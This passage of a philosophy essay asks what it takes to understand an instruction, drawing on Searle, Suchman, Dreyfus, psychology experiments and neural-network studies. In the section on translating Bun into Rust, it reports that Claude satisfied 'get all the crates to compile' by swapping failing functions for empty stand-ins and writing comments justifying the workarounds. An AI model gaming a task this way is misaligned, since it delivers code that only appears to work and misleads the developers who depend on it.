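A speaker could try to make "cut the grass" more explicit by saying "cut the grass to an even height with a mower." But the hearer would still have to know that he needn't measure each blade, and that he should move the garden hose first. If the speaker added "move anything that isn't grass," the hearer would have to know that this doesn't include the apple tree.

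Recanati finds three features in Searle's examples. First, every utterance relies on an indefinite number of assumptions. Second, changing one of them may change what counts as compliance. At a firm that sells turf, for example, "cut the grass" might well mean slicing it into strips. Third, a speaker who spells out one assumption relies on others to make the new words clear.

When Searle orders a steak in a restaurant, he assumes that the waiter won't encase it in concrete or deliver it to his house. He can easily state either assumption. His claim is only that he can't state all of them in words that need no further understanding. Limited knowledge can still cover an endless list of assumptions. A waiter who knows that the customer wants to eat the steak at this table can rule out the concrete without ever having thought about it.

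Searle had earlier defended the principle that whatever can be meant can be said. Recanati thinks this principle, taken at face value, conflicts with the Background, though Searle denied any conflict. A weaker version would survive, on which a speaker can always say outright what he would otherwise only hint at, though he would still rely on the Background in saying it.

Searle's later example of "opening the sun" makes it harder to argue that the man who stabs the lawn has understood the words and misunderstood only the speaker. People know how to open doors, books and wounds, but they have no practice of opening suns. We may still grasp some thin literal meaning, but someone ordered to open the sun wouldn't know what would count as doing it. An account of understanding instructions has to explain what he is missing.

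The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* describes the Background as a set of skills that can't be reduced to rules. But the grass example doesn't show that the hearer needs the skill of cutting grass. The paralysed woman has never mown a lawn, but she would stop a helper who tried to cut it with a bread knife. She needs to know what people do with lawns, which she could have learned by watching the neighbours.

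### The photocopier

In 1985, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman published a study of people using a large photocopier at Xerox. The copier's built-in help system showed instructions on a screen, one step at a time. Suchman filmed people using it for the first time, often in pairs so that they would talk about what they were doing. She then compared the information available to the users with the information available to the machine.

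| | Users | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The users' purpose | Knew it | Had only the job they selected |
| Their talk and gestures | Heard and saw them | Had no access |
| Covers opening and closing | Saw them | Had sensors for some of them |
| The reason for each new display | Had to guess | Had it in its program |

The program treated the selected job as the users' plan and took each change in its sensors as a step in that plan. One pair wanted to copy pages from a bound journal, and this is what happened:

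1. They followed an instruction to open the "Bound Document Aid", a large part of the copier that lifted up to uncover the glass.
2. The next instruction was to slide the document cover left over the page until it latched. The cover was a smaller part inside the aid, but they thought the whole aid was the cover. One of them noticed the word "left", but they pushed the aid down anyway.
3. The sensors registered that the aid was closed. Since the program required it to be open for this job, the screen went back to the instruction to open it.
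4. The users took the change of display as a sign that they had done the step correctly. One joked about having banged the thing down instead of sliding it.
5. Later they realized that they had already done what was on the screen. They went through the steps again, found the real cover and slid it shut. The machine then offered them the start button.

If a person repeats an instruction, the hearer can usually assume that she should do the step again or that she did it wrong. The copier repeated its instruction because the users had undone an earlier step. A human teacher standing beside them would have pointed this out by saying "not that cover."

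Suchman compares a plan to a map, which needn't show every detail because the traveller can also see the land. Users similarly handled the machine to work out what its instructions meant. One woman pulled at a latch to "lift up and to the left", but it wouldn't move that way. She looked at the picture again and realized that she was supposed to lift the whole assembly. She had used the instruction and the machine to make sense of each other. Suchman concludes that people have to work out what an instruction means in the situation where they use it, however detailed it is.

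Suchman's study doesn't show that this work takes bodily skill. The copier failed because it had only a few sensors and no way to pick up two people saying "we did that." Suchman could see from a videotape what had gone wrong. A program with a camera and a microphone would have had much of the same evidence, though it would still have had to interpret it.

David Chapman, a former artificial intelligence researcher, gives more familiar examples on his website Meaningness. A recipe may include a step for laying slices of eggplant on paper towels and salting them lightly, but no instructions for picking up a slice or dealing with one that falls on the floor. "Add two eggs" omits the step of removing the shells. Someone attaching a rail to the legs of a flat-pack bookshelf with "four bolts (J)" may find long and short bolts in the pile and have to compare one with the picture.

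The eggs and the bolts are different problems. Nearly every cook knows about eggshells, and someone who had never cooked could learn about them from a book. But no one could work out from general knowledge which bolts are on the floor. The hearer has to look, or ask someone who can see them.

Chapman also built a program, Sonja, that took advice while it played a video game. "Get the amulet" didn't specify a sequence of moves, because Sonja might have to fight off monsters on the way. When a player told it to use a knife that it didn't have, it could complain. Sonja had no body, but Chapman had designed it to be competent at the game, so it fits the repertoire requirement in much the same way as the robot Ripley.

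### Dreyfus's critique and its record

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the idea of a background to argue that the artificial intelligence research of his day would fail. Researchers then mostly wrote programs that stored facts as symbols and applied explicit rules to them. Dreyfus criticized such programs, including Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart extended the criticism to expert systems, which were meant to capture a specialist's knowledge as rules.

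His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To act sensibly on words or facts, one needs a sense of what matters in the situation.
2. People get this sense from their bodies, their goals and their culture. They use it as a skill, without consulting stored statements.
3. Nobody can replace the skill with a list of facts, because one would need the same sense of what matters to use the list.
4. Programs that work from stated facts and rules have only the list.
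5. So they can't match people's ability to deal with ordinary situations.

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, thought a machine might represent all this knowledge in symbols whether or not people do. Dreyfus replied that researchers were assuming this was possible when they should have been testing it. The third premise resembles Ryle's regress and has the same limit, because any working computer also has operations it simply performs. Dreyfus therefore also had to claim that no operations a programmer could write would pick out the relevant facts in an open-ended situation. He could support this claim only with evidence of how such programs performed.

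In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Dreyfus argued in 1965 that these predictions would fail, and they did. His opponents enjoyed it when he lost a game to a chess program called Mac Hack, but he pointed out that he had never said computers couldn't play chess. A computer beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. By 2007, Dreyfus thought the argument was over because the other side had given up.

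Dreyfus was right about the programs he criticized, but later systems are a better test of whether he was right about why they failed. Hooke (2023), in *Martin Heidegger's Concept of Understanding (Verstehen)*, argues that Dreyfus's position is vulnerable. If understanding is skilful, purposeful coping, as Dreyfus held, then a machine that coped skilfully enough would understand. Hooke prefers to base the case against machine understanding on a kind of self-understanding that he finds in Heidegger. More skilful machines would not refute that case, but it is much less clear why following "cut the cake" should require this self-understanding.

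### Written down or learned from writing

A current language model learns from examples of text, not from a list of facts about lawns, so it isn't the kind of system that Dreyfus's fourth premise describes. His argument applies to it only if the background can't be learned from writing, which is a different claim from saying that it can't be written down.

Writing can contain many examples of a pattern without describing it. Most people who grow up with English say "the big red cup" and not "the red big cup," though few could state the rule, and someone learning English can pick up the habit from novels whose authors couldn't state it either. Likewise, hardly anyone writes that eggs should go into a cake without their shells, but people do write about cracking eggs and complain about finding bits of shell in the cake. A program that predicts such sentences well has to be sensitive to something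 the writers took for granted.

Searle and Dreyfus denied that the background could be put into statements for someone to understand and apply. One could call a model's parameters a written record of the background, since they are a long list of numbers in a file, but they aren't a counterexample because nobody can read those numbers as advice about eggs. The file suggests that a machine could acquire much of the background even if Searle and Dreyfus are right about statements.

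Writing may still leave a lot out. A cook knows how hard to grip a wet slice of eggplant, and probably no one could learn this from cookbooks. But this doesn't matter much for understanding the recipe, because the paralysed woman understands it without knowing how hard to grip. A follower of Dreyfus could raise a more serious worry, that a network without a body or needs like ours will sooner or later generalize from its examples in ways that no person would. We can check this by giving models instructions and seeing how they interpret them.

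### A million lines of code

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an unusually large test. Jarred Sumner had the language model Claude translate Bun, a program he created to run and package JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Bun consisted of about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

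Sumner gave Claude much more than a short request. He writes that telling Claude to rewrite Bun without mistakes, and then praying, "is not what I did." He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. The project already had a test suite that made more than a million checks. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the work.

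Still, many individual instructions were short relative to the work they required. In a few sentences, Sumner told Claude to work out how long every field of every data structure in the program had to stay in memory. He didn't explain how to trace this through the code, and he left out most of what would make an answer sensible.

Another short instruction went wrong when Sumner asked Claude to "get all the crates to compile", which means getting each section of the program into a form that a computer can run. Claude replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but don't do anything. Any programmer would assume that the functions should still work, so this is much like mowing the cake. Claude had also begun to write long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of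 justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The finished translation passed all the tests but introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, Zig runs the code inside a certain kind of check, but Rust leaves the similar-looking check out of the released version, which in one place removed a necessary step. Human programmers make these mistakes too, and they seem less like signs of a missing human background than like the slips of a translator who trusts a word that looks the same in two languages.

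### Asking and guessing

A listener who notices that an instruction leaves out something important can ask about it. Suchman cites research by Burke on people explaining how to assemble a toy water pump. Face to face, they began with minimal descriptions and added more when the learner got stuck. When they couldn't interact with the learner, they tended to explain too much. The learner's ability to respond mattered more than whether the instructions were spoken or written.

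Coding agents, which are language models that can edit and run programs, often don't ask for needed information that a request leaves out. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ambig-SWE* by removing details from 500 descriptions of software problems, as Vaughan (2026) explains in *The Silent Guessing Problem*. Letting agents interact with a user raised the share of problems they solved by up to 74%, according to a summary of *Ambig-SWE*, but by default they went ahead without asking. They also had trouble telling complete requests from incomplete ones. The study first appeared in February 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

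Newer work suggests that the problem remains but that a different set-up helps. In *HiL Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues gave agents tasks with obstacles, such as missing information, that people had checked were real. The best agents did well with complete instructions and badly without them. The researchers blame poor judgment about when to ask, not a lack of programming ability. They point out that ordinary tests don't detect this, because an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that asked.

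*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) describes a system in which one part looks for missing information and another writes the code. It solved 69.4% of tasks with incomplete instructions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and came close to the performance of agents that had full instructions. It asked few questions about simple tasks and more about complex ones. The paper notes that developers have mostly optimized agents to work on their own. An agent may therefore fail to ask because of what its training rewarded, not because it can't notice that information is missing.

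These results are weaker evidence about the Background than they look. Vaughan (2026) reports that in ClarEval, another test, a baseline success rate fell to 8.94% when researchers made programming problems ambiguous, in some cases by removing the goal. Even a person with a lifetime of practical skill couldn't guess a deleted goal. Like the bolts on the floor, it is a particular fact that the hearer has to get from the situation or the speaker. The hearer needs the Background earlier, to notice that something is missing and that it matters. A good waiter asks how the customer wants her steak cooked, but not whether she wants it on a plate. Ana's request about the soup showed that noticing ambiguity is one mark of understanding, and these results suggest that agents do so unevenly.

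### Whether people still supply the skill

A defender of Dreyfus can say that cases like Bun do not count against him. Sumner knew which parts of the job were dangerous, saw that the empty functions were a cheat and decided what to do about it. Willison (2026) calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering," and a person did that engineering. On this view, the machine writes the code and people judge what matters, just as Suchman's users did most of the work of making sense of the copier.

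This is partly right. Without Sumner, Claude might have produced a million lines of useless code that compiled. But supervision alone doesn't show that a worker lacks the background. Builders also work from plans and have their work inspected, and nobody concludes from this that they lack a basic understanding of building. The mistake with the empty functions is stronger evidence, because a competent human programmer would be unlikely to make it without meaning to cheat.

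However, Sumner corrected the mistake by adding a rule in plain English, which counts against Dreyfus. If Claude had been missing a bodily skill that no words could convey, a sentence shouldn't have helped. The rule was also vague. It didn't define a workaround or specify how long a paragraph is, so the copies of Claude that applied it must already have had much of what they needed to see its point.

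A defender of the skill requirement can reply that everything Claude learned about cakes, lawns and functions came from texts by people, most of whom had working bodies and had cut a cake or fixed a program themselves. Perhaps there would be no background to learn if nobody had ever done these things. But, as with the paralysed woman and the word "put", this shows only that some people must have the skill for the practice to exist, not that each hearer who learns about the practice must have it.

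## How people and trained networks carry out tasks they have only been told about

Someone who is told "when you see an egg, press X" can usually do it straight away, even if she has never connected eggs with that key. Psychologists study arbitrary rules like this because nobody has practised them, so a person's response on the first trial must come from the instruction and abilities she already had. Researchers have run similar tests on neural networks, where they also control all of the network's earlier training.

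### From a statement to a readiness to act

In *Articulatory suppression during instruction encoding impedes performance in choice reaction time tasks* (2022), the psychologists van 't Wout and Jarrold showed people a row of six pictures, such as an egg, a car and a tree. Each picture's place in the row showed which of six keys to press for it. After 30 or 60 seconds the row disappeared, and the pictures appeared one at a time. When people had nothing else to do while studying the row, they pressed the wrong key on only 5.8% of trials.

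The same people also studied rows of new pictures while either repeating the word "tick" or tapping a foot to the same beat. They made errors on 14.0% of trials after talking and 7.8% after tapping. They always stopped before the test began, so the talking must have interfered with learning the rules rather than with the key presses. The rows contained no words, so people seem to have put the rules into words themselves. In a second experiment, people had 10 seconds to study some rows and a minute to study others. Talking raised the error rate by 10.7 percentage points more than tapping did when they had 10 seconds, and by 3.7 points more when they had a minute.

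People don't rely on this verbal form for long. Van ’t Wout and Jarrold cite work by Monsell and Graham, who found that people did worse when the names of the pictures sounded alike, but that this effect had shrunk after each picture had appeared four times. They also cite an experiment by Cohen-Kdoshay and Meiran, in which people had to respond to an item in the middle of the screen and ignore its neighbours. The rules were new in every round, but the neighbours affected people's responses even on the first trial, so the instruction alone had made people ready to respond to items they were trying to ignore.

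Marcel Brass and colleagues propose that people turn the words of an instruction into a model of the task, get that model ready for use, and then apply it almost automatically. Fregni, Wolfensteller and Ruge (2024), in *Initial learning in the brain*, looked for signs of this preparation by scanning the brains of 80 people. In the part of the experiment that used instructions, people saw drawings, each paired with one of four buttons, and kept their hands still. Activity in brain areas that control movement and register touch showed which rule a person was looking at. The researchers take this as evidence that people were preparing the finger movements. Like a probe in a neural network, the method shows that the information is present, but not that the brain uses it.

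Ryle's bad chess player can recite his maxims but never becomes ready to act on them. These experiments suggest that most people become ready to act on simple rules in seconds.

### Being told what not to do

Many instructions only rule something out. A basketball coach may tell a player not to shoot from a certain spot and let her decide whether to pass or dribble. In *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules*, Baumann and Ruge (2025) tested how people prepare for instructions like this.

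Thirty people saw six new words in each round. Each word appeared on the left, in the middle or on the right, and each position was matched to one of three keys. If the word was green, the person should later press the key for its position, and if it was red, either of the other two. Four of the six words then came back four times each, in the same colours but without the positions. People received a score only at the end of the round, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes along the way. They were about as accurate the first time a word came back as the fourth time.

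People responded more slowly to red words than to green ones, and the gap was just as large on the fourth appearance as on the first. If people had turned "not left" into "right" as soon as they saw it, red words should have been as easy as green ones. The delay may come partly from having two keys to choose between. But people who were slower with red words also remembered the forbidden positions better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.51. This suggests that they kept the original instruction in mind and worked from it each time. It is less clear how much they prepared in advance, because the colours reappeared during the test and they could have waited until then to prepare.

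Baumann and Ruge also describe an experiment by Dudschig and Kaup in which people followed commands such as "now right" and "not right". After "not right", the motor cortex began to prepare a movement to the right before it prepared the correct one. For a moment, the hearer was readier to do what the speaker had ruled out, so readiness to act can't be the same thing as understanding an instruction. One could reply that at that moment she had understood "right" but not yet "not". Even so, understanding the whole command requires more than that readiness.

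### Stating a rule and ignoring it

People sometimes state a rule correctly but make no attempt to follow it. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) called this goal neglect in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*. It is extremely common after damage to the frontal lobes, and it also occurs in healthy people, mostly those who score low on tests of general intelligence. It is more likely when a task is new, has several requirements at once and gives little feedback about errors.

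Elisa, Balaguer-Ballester and Parris (2016), in *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample*, describe the test that Duncan's group designed:

1. The screen says "WATCH LEFT" or "WATCH RIGHT".
2. Ten pairs of characters flash up, each for a fifth of a second. The person reads aloud any letters on her side and ignores the numbers.
3. A plus or minus sign appears. A plus means that she should watch the right side from now on, and a minus the left.
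4. Three more pairs flash up.

People with goal neglect carry on as if the sign had never appeared, yet they answer correctly when the experimenter asks them what a plus means. Elisa and colleagues gave the test to 66 adults and even put pieces of paper marked "PLUS" and "MINUS" on the matching sides of the desk. The average score was 7.02 out of 9, and people who reported more trouble paying attention in daily life tended to score lower.

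*Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2013) describes a 2008 experiment that makes it less likely that these people were only reciting the rule without understanding it. People saw two numbers, each inside a coloured shape. If the shapes matched in colour or in form but not both, they had to press a key on the side of the larger number. Otherwise they had to do nothing. Half of the people also learned to add up any numbers that appeared without shapes. The experimenters told them that no such numbers would appear in the main test, and none did. But they were much more likely than the others to neglect one of the rules for numbers in shapes, for instance by pressing a key when the shapes matched completely.

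Both groups heard the same rules about shapes and did the same task. People who neglected a rule could often still state it afterwards, so the extra rule seems to have made the others harder to use, not harder to understand. In their own experiments, Bhandari and Duncan found that extra rules had this effect only if they belonged to the same part of the task as the others. They also found that neglect developed over the first few trials, as people began to use the instructions.

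Someone with goal neglect knows what the experimenter wants, can read letters on either side of a screen, and is trying to do the task, but still doesn't do what the experimenter asked. So knowing what a speaker wants, having the skill to do it, and being willing to cooperate don't guarantee that a person follows an instruction. Some robot policies similarly register an instruction but make a movement that doesn't match it.

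### Whether action words need the motor system

The people in Fregni's experiment knew they would soon have to press buttons, so the activity in their motor cortex may have come from preparing to act rather than from understanding the rule. Fregni and colleagues describe an earlier study that supports this reading. Participants saw rules that they would later have to either carry out or just recall. In both cases, researchers could identify a rule from activity in the frontal and parietal lobes while participants were looking at it. During the pause that followed, researchers could identify the rule only when participants would have to carry it out.

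Some psychologists make the much stronger claim that understanding a verb such as "kick" requires the motor system to simulate kicking. If they are right, the specific-skill requirement would have a basis in the brain, because someone whose motor system couldn't simulate an action wouldn't fully understand the word for it.

For years the best-known evidence was the action-sentence compatibility effect. *Spatial and Motor Aspects in the “Action-Sentence Compatibility Effect”* describes how Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People answered faster when the movement matched the one in the sentence. *Sentence-based mental simulations* gives the example "Courtney handed you the notebook", which should speed up a movement towards the body.

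Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, failed to find the effect. The team included both Glenberg and Kaschak. According to *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, 18 laboratories tested more than 1,000 people, enough to detect even a small effect, and the average was close to zero. Oddly, the results in almost every laboratory formed two clusters, one showing the expected effect and the other its opposite.

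A defender of the theory could say that the motor system was active in both clusters but helped some people and hindered others. The procedure was also complicated, since people heard the sentences and had to work out on each trial whether to respond and in which direction. But if understanding the sentence consisted in simulating the movement, it would be strange for the simulation to help some people who understood the sentence and hinder others. Even a reliable effect might not show much, because, as *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out, people may react only to the last few words, such as "to you", and not to the meaning of the whole sentence.

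Studies of patients have had mixed results. *An investigation of semantic similarity judgments about action and non-action verbs* cites a study of 34 people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Those with more wasting in the motor cortex had more trouble understanding action verbs, but not nouns for objects. It also cites a study of 27 stroke patients that found no match between the damaged motor areas and the kinds of action the patients had trouble identifying. *Brain Signatures of Embodied Semantics and Language* also describes the evidence from people with sensory and motor impairments as mixed.

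People born without hands or arms are a more direct test, because they have never been able to make hand movements. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* reports that they recognize mimed hand actions as efficiently as other people. The study also found that simulating a movement can help people recognize it when conditions are difficult. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* summarizes several earlier studies in which people born without hands understood hand actions as accurately and quickly as other people.

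These studies showed people actions, not words. But it would be surprising if someone could recognize a person miming hammering but couldn't learn what "hammer" means because she has no hands. The evidence from psychology therefore gives little support to the specific-skill requirement. At most, being able to do an action makes it a little easier to recognize. The studies don't count against the repertoire requirement, because people born without arms have practised plenty of other movements, and many use their feet for things others do by hand.

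### Networks that practised 45 tasks

The same problem affects every experiment on adults, who bring a lifetime of practice to the task. Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014), in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, divide the control of action into detecting a signal, selecting an action and executing it. Someone told to press X when an egg appears can already recognize eggs and press keys, so the instruction only has to connect the two. Researchers can choose which abilities a neural network has before it receives the instruction.

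Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, built small networks to perform 50 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments. In each task, the network receives one or more signals that have a direction and a strength, like lights of different brightness around the edge of a clock face. The signals arrive through two channels, which represent two senses. The network then either indicates a direction or gives no response. In one task it has to point towards the signal, in another it has to point the opposite way, and in others it has to compare two signals.

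Each task had 20 differently worded instructions, 15 for training and 5 for testing. An existing language model converted each instruction into a list of 64 numbers, which the network received along with the signals. In the main experiments, the language model stayed fixed, and training adjusted only the last step of the conversion and the network that produced the responses.

The researchers trained each network on 45 tasks and then tested it on the other five, with no practice at all. They repeated this with different language models, and with two networks that received no language. One of these got an arbitrary code for each task. The other got a code that the researchers had written by hand to show exactly how the tasks were related. These are the average scores on the first attempt at a new task:

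| What told the network which task to do | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Arbitrary code | 39% |
| GPT-2 | 57% |
| List of the words in the instruction | 64% |
| GPT-2 XL, a larger version | 68% |
| CLIP, trained to match captions with pictures | 68% |
| SBERT, trained to compare the meanings of sentences | 79% |
| SBERT, large version | 83% |
| Code showing how the tasks are related | 88% |

The network with the arbitrary code scored as high as 39% because the tasks share some features, such as waiting for a cue before responding. The word list did better than GPT-2 even though it ignored word order. The presence of "stronger" or "weaker" in an instruction is enough to give a network a good deal of information.

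Both GPT models in the experiment were versions of GPT-2, which had been trained only to predict the next word. SBERT had additional training in judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Riveland and Pouget argue that this training mattered more than size, since the best SBERT model outperformed GPT-2 XL, which was about five times as large. The result is weak evidence about current language models, which are far larger and have usually had instruction tuning.

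The researchers tested whether the networks were using the instructions by giving them the signals from one new task with the instruction for another. Scores fell most for the networks that had done best. If those networks had been inferring the task from the signals, the wrong instruction shouldn't have lowered their scores so much.

All the networks that used language did worse on the thirty tasks whose instructions needed an "if", such as responding to the first signal only if it is stronger than the second. The network with the hand-written code also did worse on these tasks, but its scores fell less than those of most of the others. So part of the difficulty seems to come from the more complicated sentences, and not just from the tasks.

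### A new task from three old ones

Riveland and Pouget explain their best results as composition of practised skills, meaning that the network puts a new task together from parts of tasks it has already practised. In one of their examples, two signals of different strengths arrive in each channel. The network has practised three tasks:

- pointing to the stronger signal in channel 1
- pointing to the stronger signal in channel 2
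- pointing to the weaker signal in channel 2

The new task is to point to the weaker signal in channel 1.

As a simplified picture, give each task two numbers. The first is 0 for "stronger" and 1 for "weaker", and the second is the channel. The three practised tasks are then (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2). Taking the task "stronger in channel 2" away from "weaker in channel 2" leaves just the change from stronger to weaker:

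(1, 2) − (0, 2) = (1, 0)

Adding that change to "stronger in channel 1" gives the new task:

(0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1)

Real networks have much longer lists of numbers, and nobody assigns a meaning to each one. But in both the best network's activity and its numbers for the instructions, the change from "stronger" to "weaker" was roughly the same in both channels. It scored 82% on the new task at the first attempt. The network with GPT-2 XL hadn't separated "stronger" from "weaker" in this way and scored only 6%, lower than the 22% of the network with the arbitrary code. Some of its units kept responding as if the task were still to find the stronger signal.

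The researchers tested this explanation on other tasks. They trained classifiers to tell "stronger" from "weaker" using activity from channel 2, then tried them on activity from channel 1. The better such classifiers carried over to a new task, the better the network tended to do on it, with a correlation of 0.61. This fits the explanation, but a correlation doesn't prove that the shared structure causes the success.

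The networks could also describe a task in words. The researchers withheld the instruction and let a network find the right 64 numbers from feedback about its errors. A second network, which had learned to produce instructions from the first one's activity, then wrote a description of the task. A partner network given this description scored 93% on average if it had practised the tasks and 78% if it hadn't. When the researchers copied the 64 numbers straight into a partner that had practised the tasks, it scored only 31%, because its internal connections were different from the first network's. The words worked better because both networks had learned to connect them with the same tasks.

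### Made-up words

Riveland and Pouget's networks received new instructions made of familiar words. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested people and networks on words they had to learn from examples. Lake and Baroni were responding to an old argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn that neural networks can't systematically combine what they know, as a child does when she learns to skip and can then understand "skip backwards".

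In the experiment, 25 people saw 14 made-up instructions, each with a row of coloured circles as the correct response. They then had to respond to 10 new instructions. In a simplified version, "lom" might go with a red circle, "pib" with a blue one, and "lom tev" with three red ones. The right response to "pib tev" would then be three blue circles.

People gave exactly the right response 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the response had to be longer than any they had seen. In about a quarter of their mistakes, they treated every word as the name of one circle, as if "tev" were another colour.

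Lake and Baroni trained their network on a long series of small puzzles of this kind. The words changed meaning from puzzle to puzzle, so the network couldn't succeed by memorizing them and had to work out their meanings from each puzzle's examples. The researchers then stopped adjusting its connections and gave it the same test as the people. It was right 82.4% of the time when they sampled from its possible answers, and the best version made no mistakes when they took only its most probable answers.

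The network behaves like people partly because the researchers trained it to make human kinds of errors about as often as people do. Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders could also object that people don't need to practise on many similar puzzles first. Lake and Baroni accept that they have modelled adults' skills and not how adults acquire them. But the network used a standard design, with no rules added by hand, so the experiment does answer the claim that ordinary networks can't combine words systematically.

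Its repertoire was also very different from that of Riveland and Pouget's networks, because it had only practised reading examples and producing symbols. If this counts as understanding "pib tev", the practised abilities behind it needn't be bodily ones. A defender of the repertoire requirement can easily accept this, because carrying out "pib tev" only takes producing a row of symbols. That ability wouldn't help much with "put the red cup on the shelf", which requires moving an object.

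### Carrying out and understanding

Riveland and Pouget's results show that a hearer with practised abilities can carry out a new task from an instruction alone. If that counts as understanding the instruction, then having such abilities can be enough for understanding, at least for simple tasks. A defender of the orientation requirement would deny that it counts, because the network has no purposes that the instruction could affect.

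The results don't show that a repertoire is necessary. The researchers scored whether the networks carried out the tasks. A network that had never practised producing responses would have scored badly whether or not it understood anything, just as the paralysed woman would fail a test of putting cups on shelves.

In a harder version of the experiment, the researchers held back four to six tasks from the same family instead of five assorted ones, so that the network had practised few closely related tasks. The two SBERT networks fell to 71% and 72%. The network with the hand-written code fell even further, from 88% to 72%, although it received an accurate description of each new task and had no sentences to interpret. This suggests that the networks mainly lacked the practised parts they needed to carry out the tasks, rather than a grasp of the words.

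There is also some evidence that networks can learn part of what they need without practising the tasks. In the SBERT networks, the common difference between tasks such as "stronger" and "weaker" already appeared in the middle layers of the language model, which had learned only from text and stayed fixed while the rest of the network practised. With GPT-2, this difference appeared mostly in the last step of the conversion, which practice had adjusted. Practice also helped SBERT a little. The larger SBERT model's score rose from 83% to 86% when the researchers let training on the tasks adjust its last layers.

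A defender of the repertoire requirement can argue that SBERT had only sorted sentences by how their meanings are related, and that the network turned these relations into an understanding of what to do by connecting them with its practised responses. The objection is reasonable, since even a bare list of words contains some of the same information.

A better test would use a network that had never carried out any of the tasks. Researchers could show it recordings of other networks' attempts and ask which ones complied with a new instruction. If it chose correctly, it would have one of the marks of understanding without having practised any part of the task. It would probably need practice at judging other attempts first, and a defender of the skill requirement could count that as a repertoire too. But the requirement would then be much weaker than the claim that a hearer must have practised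 abilities she could combine to carry out the task.

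## Arguments that language models cannot understand instructions

Riveland and Pouget's networks could carry out new tasks from instructions alone, but many philosophers and linguists would deny that the networks understood them. They would say the same of language models, for three main reasons. The first is that running a program is never enough for understanding. The second is that no system could learn what words mean from text alone. The third is that words mean something only when they come from someone who has intentions or a place in a community.

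### The man with the rulebook

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines that he is alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and he uses an English rulebook to match the shapes he sees to the shapes he should hand back. He doesn't know it, but the sheets contain a story about a man who ordered a hamburger, along with questions about the story, and the shapes he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand the story.

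Searle was replying to people who claimed that a story-answering program by Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood its stories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a broader target, the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal role and not the material that plays the role. Applied to instructions, the argument runs:

1. By following the rulebook, the man does everything the program does.
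2. If a note asks in Chinese for a shorter version of the story, the room can produce one, but nothing in the room understands the note.
3. So running the program isn't enough for understanding instructions in Chinese.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that the room lacks.
5. So the computer doesn't understand them either.

Defenders of the "systems reply" reject the second premise. They agree that the man doesn't understand the note, but they think the whole system does, including the man, the rulebook and the paper. Searle answers that the man could memorize everything and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also objects that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since one can describe digestion as processing information.

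The man who has memorized the rules might contain something that understands Chinese even though he can't report it in English. Searle thinks this part of him would know only that one squiggle follows another. But *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that someone outside could ask any arithmetic question in Chinese, such as what four times thirty-seven is. There are infinitely many such questions, so a finite rulebook can't list all the answers and has to contain a method for multiplying. The man would be multiplying without knowing it. This doesn't show that anything in the room understands, but it makes the second premise less obvious than it seems if one pictures the rulebook as a long list of squiggles.

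The man in Searle's Chinese room does understand one set of instructions, the English rules. Margaret Boden built her "English reply" on this. In a passage quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Problem Set 04*, she argues that running a program always involves understanding, "at least of the rule-book". According to the same university's *Boden's Reply*, she reasons that programs aren't purely formal, because they make things happen. *Weak Strong AI* extends her reply, claiming that a computer can achieve some kinds of understanding just by running a program. Searle would disagree. He says that an automatic door "understands instructions" from its photoelectric cell only metaphorically, because people built the door for their own purposes.

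Boden's reply seems too quick, because nobody inside a computer reads the rules. Its circuits just perform elementary operations. But this difference also weakens Searle's argument. If we can't infer anything about the computer from the man's knowledge of English, because the computer has no such reader, it is hard to see why we could infer much from his ignorance of Chinese. Searle might reply that if a program can't give understanding even to a man, it can't give it to a machine. But his opponents never claimed that a program gives understanding to whoever carries out its steps.

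The robot reply is that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that, without his knowing it, some of the Chinese symbols he receives could come from a camera, and some of those he hands back could move the robot's arm. He would be sending "instructions" to the motors and still understand only the English rules. He adds that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that symbol manipulation isn't enough for understanding. That point is fair against Schank's supporters, but the rest of his answer again depends on what one part of the system knows.

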